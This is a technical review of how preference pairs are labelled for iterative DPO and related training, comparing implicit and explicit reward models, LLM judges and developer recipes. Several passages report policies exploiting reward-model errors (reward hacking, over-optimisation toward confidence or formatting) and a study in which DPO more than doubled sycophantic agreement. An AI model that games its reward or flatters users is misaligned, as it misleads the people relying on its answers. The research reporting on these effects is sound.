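Chen and colleagues did not use explicit reward models in their training runs, but they did compare the labels from such models with those from the implicit reward. They trained an explicit reward model from the same starting model as Zephyr and on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4o then chose the better response in each of 500 pairs from the first round of DICE. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice on 69.8% of the pairs, the explicit reward model on 62.4%, and a public reward model trained on 555,000 pairs on 65.6%.

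This experiment addresses a gap in the accuracy tests, which did not measure how well an implicit reward ranks its own policy's responses. It is the strongest evidence here against using an explicit reward model trained on the same data.

However, the test favours the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from DICE's dataset, which pairs the best and worst of 16 responses by DICE's own length-corrected score, so the implicit reward differs widely between the two responses in each pair. An accuracy of 69.8% on such pairs corresponds to only about 57% on random pairs, under the normal model used earlier for accuracy and ignoring the length penalty. If an explicit reward model were used in the loop, its scores would also determine the best and worst responses, and its accuracy on those pairs would probably be higher than 62.4%.

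A fairer test would have each labeller choose a pair from the same 16 responses, then have people judge both pairs. DICE shows that the implicit reward can be a useful labeller, but not that it is a better one. Chen and colleagues found that the policy stopped improving after about three rounds, and warn that training can collapse if the first round of DPO leaves a poor implicit reward.

### A language model as the judge

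An LLM judge is the other way to avoid training a reward model. Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced self-rewarding models, in which the policy learns to grade from example evaluations, then grades its own responses and trains on the resulting pairs. Guo and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model give feedback on the policy's latest responses during training, an approach called online AI feedback. Chen and colleagues report that in this work offline DPO soon overfitted its dataset, while DPO with online feedback was more stable and performed much better. That result supports fresh labels in general, because it compares fresh labels with fixed ones, not two kinds of labeller.

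Chen and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to self-grading. When they prompted the policy to grade its own responses, it ended 5.8 to 6.6 points behind DICE. The prompt asked for a whole-number score from 0 to 5, so scoring 16 responses was certain to produce ties, and they suspect the scores were too coarse to separate good responses. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they also did not train the model to evaluate responses, so the baseline may understate what self-rewarding can do.

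A model that is only prompted to judge is also less accurate than a reward model trained from the same network. When Dong and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge responses on RewardBench, it scored 44.3% on difficult chat and 73.5% on reasoning. After they trained the same model as an explicit reward model, it scored 65.1% and 86.4%. The reward model had learned mainly from GPT-4's labels, so this is partly a comparison between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 as judges.

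*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several labelling methods in full training runs, all starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct and using prompts from UltraFeedback. One method was Meta-Rewarding, a later version of self-rewarding in which the model also judges its own judgements. Another used an explicit reward model, which appears to be the one from *RLHF Workflow*, since the two have identical RewardBench scores.

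| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Meta-Rewarding, three rounds | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| One round of DPO, explicit reward model | 44.3 | 33.1 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds, same reward model | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, two policy updates | 54.1 | 38.4 |

After the first round, Meta-Rewarding and iterative DPO were almost level, at 34.2% and 33.6%. Over the next two rounds, Meta-Rewarding gained 3.3 points and iterative DPO gained 13.6. The explicit reward model was trained on hundreds of thousands of outside preference pairs, while the policy in Meta-Rewarding judged responses without that extra data. The comparison is fair for a developer who can download a good reward model, but it doesn't show which labeller would make better use of the same data.

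Shi and colleagues sampled responses from the starting policy, labelled them with the explicit reward model and ran DPO once (third row of the table). This gained 21.2 points, compared with 24.1 for iterative DPO. If both runs used the same number of prompts, sampling again from the updated policies added only 2.9 points.

### Retraining the reward model from the policy's progress

Mutual-Taught, the method in the last row, keeps the reward model up to date without new human labels. Shi and colleagues divide the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and use one for each of these steps:

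1. The current policy writes five responses per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO updates the policy.
2. The old and new policies each answer the same prompts. The method marks the new policy's response as better and retrains the reward model on these pairs.
3. The updated policy writes new responses, the retrained reward model ranks them, and DPO updates the policy again.

Marking the newer response as better will sometimes be wrong, so Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the old reward model scores the earlier response higher by more than one standard deviation of the scores. They also save the policy every 50 steps and keep the version whose responses the reward model most often scores above its predecessor's.

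Mutual-Taught scored 6.9 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2, although its policy trained on only two thirds of the prompts. The choice of saved policies might account for some of that lead. A cleaner test kept the rest of the procedure but retrained the reward model only on pairs it had labelled earlier, without the comparisons between old and new policies. This lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.3 points, close to the level of ordinary iterative DPO, so the comparisons between policies seem to account for most of the improvement. Mixing both kinds of pair gave the best results, probably because the earlier labels keep the reward model from losing what it had already learned.

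The retrained reward model also helped a different policy. Shi and colleagues used each version to label the preference pairs for one round of DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct. The win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model and 46.8% with the final one.

No step adds new human judgement. If the original reward model overrates confident answers, the first policy update makes them more common, so the newer response in each pair usually sounds more confident. The method marks the newer response as better, and the retrained reward model learns to favour confidence even more. The filter can't catch this, because it uses the original reward model, which has the same bias.

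Human judgement therefore enters through the preference data used to train the original reward model. Shi and colleagues partly preserve this link to human judgement by restarting from the original reward model each time they retrain. They acknowledge that the policy may over-optimise if updates continue without limit.

RewardBench provides a partial check, since its labels don't come from the loop. The reward model's average rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, and almost all of the gain was in reasoning, which rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Its score fell by 1.2 points on ordinary chat, rose by 1.2 on difficult chat, and didn't change on safety. Treating newer responses as better seems to work when the policy is actually improving, as it apparently was in reasoning. For chat, the evidence of better labels comes mainly from GPT-4's judgments, which increasingly favoured the responses that the retrained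 models picked. D2PO's approach of updating the labeller with a few new true labels is safer when a developer can get them.

### Reasoning tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and code, a program can often replace the reward model as the labeller. The policy writes several solutions, and the program checks the final answers or runs the code. A correct solution becomes the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected response. The policy can't earn a better label just by writing longer or more confident answers, but it may still reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

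The limitation is that such a check can only separate right from wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ attempts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With 8 attempts, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer to pair is 99% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, 57% for one that it solves nine times in ten, and 8% for one that it solves 99 times in 100. The supply of pairs therefore shrinks as the policy improves, unless the developer adds harder problems. Very hard problems also yield few pairs, because almost every attempt is wrong. A reward model can still produce a pair when every attempt is right, but the preference then reflects style or noise.

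Training on general chat preferences is a poor substitute for checking answers. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on UltraFeedback, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DP3O is their method for passing an explicit reward model's probabilities to offline DPO.

| Model | Before preference training | Offline DPO | DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
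| Mistral 7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 43.3 |

Both methods raised the chat scores, but offline DPO lowered the mathematics scores by 6 to 8 points. Using the explicit reward model's probabilities recovered 1.8 points for Mistral and 4.6 for Llama 3. In Dong and colleagues' runs, by contrast, both offline and iterative DPO improved accuracy on the same test, from 74.2% to about 80%. Their starting policy had already trained on several mathematics datasets, so the difference may have little to do with the labeller. A developer who checks only AlpacaEval 2 could miss a large loss in mathematics.

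### Using a reward model in DPO or in reinforcement learning

A developer with a good reward model doesn't have to use it for DPO. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is now a common alternative, and it also samples several responses to each prompt. It gives each response an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. For the four basil responses, with scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the advantages are 1.40, 0.39, −0.50 and −1.28. Iterative DPO would use only the preference for the first response over the last. GRPO uses all four responses and the gaps between their scores, which helps if the scores are well calibrated but makes training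 worse when a large gap is an error.

The two methods also differ in how often they draw new responses. *RLHF Workflow* sampled three batches, while GRPO samples from the current policy at every training step. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) measures the benefit of repeated sampling for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. On the test set, three rounds scored 3.2 percentage points higher than one (interval 0.2 to 6.2), and GRPO scored another 7.7 points higher (interval 3.7 to 11.7). Repeating the rounds therefore accounted for about 30% of GRPO's advantage over a single round. The 3.2-point gain is not much larger than the difference of up to 2.3 points from evaluating the same model on another machine. On problems unlike the training data, repeating the rounds made almost no difference.

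Iterative DPO refreshes its responses only a few times, like the repeated fine-tuning, but it learns from failures and compares responses to the same prompt, like GRPO. In this experiment, GRPO also used a larger learning rate and more samples, and refreshed its responses 300 times. The remaining 70% of GRPO's advantage reflects all of these differences together, so one can't infer how much of it iterative DPO would gain.

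The result also comes from tasks where the training signal depends on whether an answer is correct. A policy that follows a learned reward model's scores more closely also picks up more of its mistakes, so frequent sampling could speed up over-optimisation as well as improvement. A useful comparison would give iterative DPO and GRPO the same reward model, prompts and number of responses, then track both the reward model's scores and an independent measure of quality.

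Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% for their iterative DPO model and 22.9% for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was trained with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. The two models share a base model but were trained on different instruction and preference data, so the difference can't be attributed to the algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results raise the further possibility of using the reward model without any sampling. For Mistral 7B, they describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO on chat at about half the training time. However, they show this comparison in a plot without printing the scores, and their own table doesn't support their similar claim for the simulated annotator. DP3O's lead over other offline methods is also smaller than they state. On AlpacaEval 2, it beats the strongest baseline, which matches the reward model's scores directly, by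 1.0 point. The 2.5-point lead they report is the gap to ordinary DPO.

### Biases that the labeller shares with the judge

Most of these chat results depend on GPT-4 for both training labels and evaluation. Both of Lin and colleagues' labellers and the starting models for DICE were trained on GPT-4's labels, as was Dong and colleagues' reward model for the most part. GPT-4 then judged the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2. A labeller that matches GPT-4's preferences more closely will therefore tend to produce a higher-scoring policy, even where people would disagree with GPT-4.

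This could exaggerate the advantage of an explicit reward model. Lin and colleagues' accuracy tests allow a rough check. After training on UltraFeedback, their explicit Gemma 2B labeller led the implicit reward by 4.3 points on Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the responses, and by an average of 2.8 points on the four unfamiliar datasets with human labels. The datasets differ in other ways, so the smaller lead may not be due to the switch from GPT-4 to human labels.

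A policy's rank on a benchmark can depend heavily on the length of its answers. Of the three policies in Dong and colleagues' labeller comparison, the one trained with a length penalty came first on AlpacaEval 2 but last on Arena-Hard, behind even the policy trained on UltraRM-13B's labels. Because the penalised policy wrote much shorter answers, Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard should adjust for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does.

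Adjusting for length doesn't remove a preference for formatting. After iterative DPO, the policy used more bullet points, bold text and numbered lists, and Dong and colleagues consider this clearer structure a key reason for the higher win rate. Some readers would agree that these answers are better, but if the reward model and the judge both scored lists higher, the win rate would rise even if the content had not improved.

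The judge's settings also affect the score. The same iterative DPO model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with the standard configuration and 37.2% with one that agrees better with human evaluators. That difference is about twice the gap between the two labellers in Lin and colleagues' run. Dong and colleagues had another version of their model with a 44.8% win rate, but its academic scores fell significantly. They used human evaluation on some randomly chosen prompts to choose which version to release.

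Using a judge from another family reduces the overlap. Chen and colleagues used Mistral Large instead of GPT-4 as the Arena-Hard judge, and DICE still beat self-grading by 39.1% to 28.0% with Llama 3 as the policy. Human comparisons would be better, and a developer choosing between two labellers doesn't need many. If people compare the two trained policies on 500 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a preference of 55% to 45%.

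## What model developers report using

Few developers have described using this method to train a large model. Of four detailed recipes published in 2024, only one used an explicit reward model to label pairs for DPO. The others relied on people, GPT-4o, or programs that check answers. A developer's technical report is good evidence that a recipe works at scale, but usually weak evidence about the labeller's effect, because developers change the data, models and training settings at the same time.

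### Four recipes from 2024

Meta describes its recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), NVIDIA in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in *Tulu 3* (2024).

| Model | Source of the responses | Labeller | Rounds | Other uses of a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Two different recent models | People | 6 | Choosing examples to imitate, filtering data |
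| Nemotron-4 340B | Several intermediate models, or the best one alone | Answer checks where possible, otherwise an LLM judge and later a reward model | 1 of DPO, 3 of a variant | Filtering data |
| Qwen2.5 | The policy as it was before DPO | Answer checks, with human and automated review | 1 | Reinforcement learning |
| Tülu 3 | A pool of models, sometimes including the policy before DPO | GPT-4o | 1 | Experiments with PPO, initialising its value model |

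Of the four developers, only Meta describes retraining its reward model every round, but human annotators labelled its DPO pairs. They also rated how strongly they preferred one response, and Meta trained only on pairs in the top two of four levels. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the preference data to date but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. Wolf and colleagues' simulations support pooling the data for the reward model, and using recent pairs for DPO keeps them close to the policy's current outputs.

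Meta instead used its reward model to choose examples for the policy to imitate. A recent version of Llama 3 generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one went into the next round of supervised fine-tuning. Meta also filtered its training data with two scores, one from the reward model and one from Llama 3 acting as a judge. The two scores often disagreed, and Meta found the most good examples by keeping any that received a high score from either. This rule works for filtering, but it can't determine which response in a pair is better when the scores disagree.

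Alibaba used DPO for tasks that it considered hard for a reward model to judge, including mathematics, code and precise instructions. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy answered new questions. Responses that passed checks became the chosen ones and those that failed became the rejected ones, which gave about 150,000 pairs.

Alibaba used Qwen2.5's reward model in a later GRPO stage aimed at qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. It trained the reward model on responses from models at several stages of training, which should have kept the policy's later responses closer to the reward model's training data. Alibaba also prioritized prompts whose responses had widely varying scores. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model gives every response nearly the same score.

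### NVIDIA's switch from an LLM judge to a reward model

NVIDIA's recipe is the closest to iterative DPO with an explicit reward model. When a prompt had a known answer or a requirement that a program could check, NVIDIA used that check to label the pair. For other prompts, it first used an LLM judge and kept a pair only if the judge preferred the same response in both orders. It later switched to its own reward model, which was right on 87% of RewardBench's difficult chat questions, compared with 54% for the judge.

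This is the most direct reason any of the four developers gives for choosing a reward model as the labeller, but the judge was weak. On the same questions, the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* lists two versions of GPT-4 at 74% and 75%. Discarding inconsistent verdicts may have made the judge's labels more accurate than its benchmark score suggests. NVIDIA doesn't report training one policy with each labeller, so the effect on the finished model is unknown.

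NVIDIA built the reward model on the 340-billion-parameter base model and trained it on only about 10,000 human-annotated examples. It predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and its score is a weighted sum of the five. NVIDIA found that predicting ratings was better than learning from comparisons at separating real helpfulness from length.

After one stage of DPO on 160,000 pairs, NVIDIA ran three iterations of a variant called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) on 300,000 pairs. RPO uses the gap between the two reward-model scores as well as their order. With NVIDIA's settings, it amounts to the weighted loss for predicted probabilities described earlier, so a rejected response that is only slightly worse gets only a small push downwards. But the reward model was trained to predict ratings, not the outcomes of comparisons, so the gap between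 its scores may not match the strength of preference that the loss assumes.

The table shows scores after each stage. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the rest are percentages. HumanEval tests coding, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions when a program can check the result.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
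| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The largest change is a 16.5-point rise on IFEval in the first RPO iteration. NVIDIA also nearly doubled the number of preference pairs and relaxed its quality filter, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of using score gaps. The reward model may have contributed little to the gain, since programs could check many of the instruction-following responses.

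NVIDIA describes only one dataset for the three RPO iterations, each of which used the previous iteration's model as both the starting point and the reference. If it reused the same pairs, the later gains came from letting the policy move further from the original model, not from new responses. NVIDIA added new responses less often, when it replaced the model that generated its data with a stronger one and used the new data to align a better base model.

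Meta and NVIDIA both added a term to the DPO loss that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, so that it would keep writing good responses. NVIDIA saw the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall while the gap between them grew, as Fisch and colleagues predicted from the DPO loss.

That term makes the quality of the chosen response matter, not just its rank. NVIDIA therefore used its reward model to select pairs in which the chosen response was good enough to imitate. An implicit reward would be poorly suited for this because its values aren't comparable between prompts.

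### How much the choice of LLM judge mattered

Ai2 tested labellers directly, although all of them were LLM judges. In the normal *Tulu 3* recipe, GPT-4o rates four responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response becomes the rejected one. For the test, five judges labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and their responses, and Ai2 ran DPO on each set of labels.

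| Judge | Average over all benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 |

The averages differ by only 0.7 points. Training settings mattered more in another Ai2 experiment, which used a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the response. Making one pass over the data instead of three, with the other settings unchanged, raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3.

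The choice of labeller may still matter in iterative DPO. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different ability, so many of its pairs should be easier to order than two responses from one policy. Dong and colleagues found a large difference between two explicit reward models.

Ai2 also got better results when some pairs compared a response from the policy, as it was before DPO, with one from another model than when all responses came from other models. It began its final mix with only 19,444 such pairs, alongside 96,911 pairs written entirely by other models.

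Ai2 trained an explicit reward model, but used it for PPO. On the same prompts, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on average. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. Ai2 hadn't tuned the reward model, so the comparison is better evidence of how much compute PPO needs than of how well it could perform. Meta also preferred DPO to PPO, reporting that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval.

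### Pairs without a labeller

Ai2 kept DPO for its 2025 reasoning models but stopped labelling individual pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen 3 32B writes the chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B writes the rejected one. Ai2 relies on the larger model being better overall instead of having a judge compare the two responses.

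The method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of either one. Ai2 had found that further fine-tuning on Qwen 3 32B's responses made its model worse, but training the model to prefer those responses to much weaker ones still improved it. The table gives the 7B model's scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
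|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO produced nearly all of the improvement in programming and most of it in competition mathematics, while reinforcement learning did more for logic puzzles and instruction following. Later reinforcement learning can also undo gains from DPO. DPO raised the 32B model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1% to 78.6%, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 74.2%, and a longer run returned it to 69.1%.

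None of the responses come from the policy, so this is offline DPO. Ai2 did without a judge partly because its earlier method needed a varied pool of models to give the judge useful contrasts, and few models with openly available reasoning existed. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long chain of reasoning, Ai2 added pairs labelled by an LLM judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

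Doing without a labeller can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a DPO dataset of 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, used to train the 7B model. After DPO, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user when it shouldn't) more than doubled, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than after training on only the delta-learning pairs.

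One plausible explanation is that a fixed rule trains the policy on every consistent difference between the large model and the small one, including differences that aren't improvements. A judge that compares both responses can reject some of the large model's responses when they are worse. The two sets of pairs may differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results was due to the judge.

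DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to labels. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that became less accurate when its developers first ran DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs, although the same recipe had caused no such problem with an ordinary model. Instella-MoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and its training normally includes adjustments that spread the work evenly among them. The developers suspected that these adjustments were unsuited to DPO's much lower learning rate. After they turned the adjustments off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

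### The place of DPO beside reinforcement learning

Some recent recipes still use DPO, but it is no longer a routine step for reasoning models. According to *Olmo 3*, most recent projects to build such models had skipped preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. Ai2 and NVIDIA now take different approaches, but two developers are too few to show how common each approach is, and closed developers publish little about how they label preferences.

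Ai2 combines DPO with reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, in which a program rewards the policy for correct answers. This approach makes little use of an explicit reward model. When Ai2 added reward-model scores to the checkable rewards in its *Tulu 3* experiments, GSM8K results were worse than with the checks alone, and average scores became noisier.

The reward model still helped as a starting point for PPO's value model. GRPO has no value model, so this use disappeared as well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the models before Olmo 3, notes that training the 32B version no longer required a reward model after the switch to GRPO.

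NVIDIA still uses a reward model, but now in reinforcement learning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model, which writes its judgement as text instead of computing a score through an added output layer. The training data included human preferences from the website behind Chatbot Arena, and NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve the model's judgements. The model combines features of an explicit reward model and an LLM judge.

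NVIDIA cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry ones and so reduced the risk that the policy would exploit their errors. Its own model's accuracy on RM-Bench, the benchmark of subtle errors, rose steadily during training. That improvement alone doesn't show that the model is better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on many kinds of task at once was more stable than training on them in separate stages, and less prone to reward hacking. Reinforcement learning for the larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is still partly split into stages. It starts with checkable rewards across many tasks, continues with software engineering, where responses take much longer to generate, and finishes with RLHF to improve instruction following and conversation quality. None of these stages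 uses DPO, so human preferences now enter through the reward in RLHF rather than through labelled pairs.
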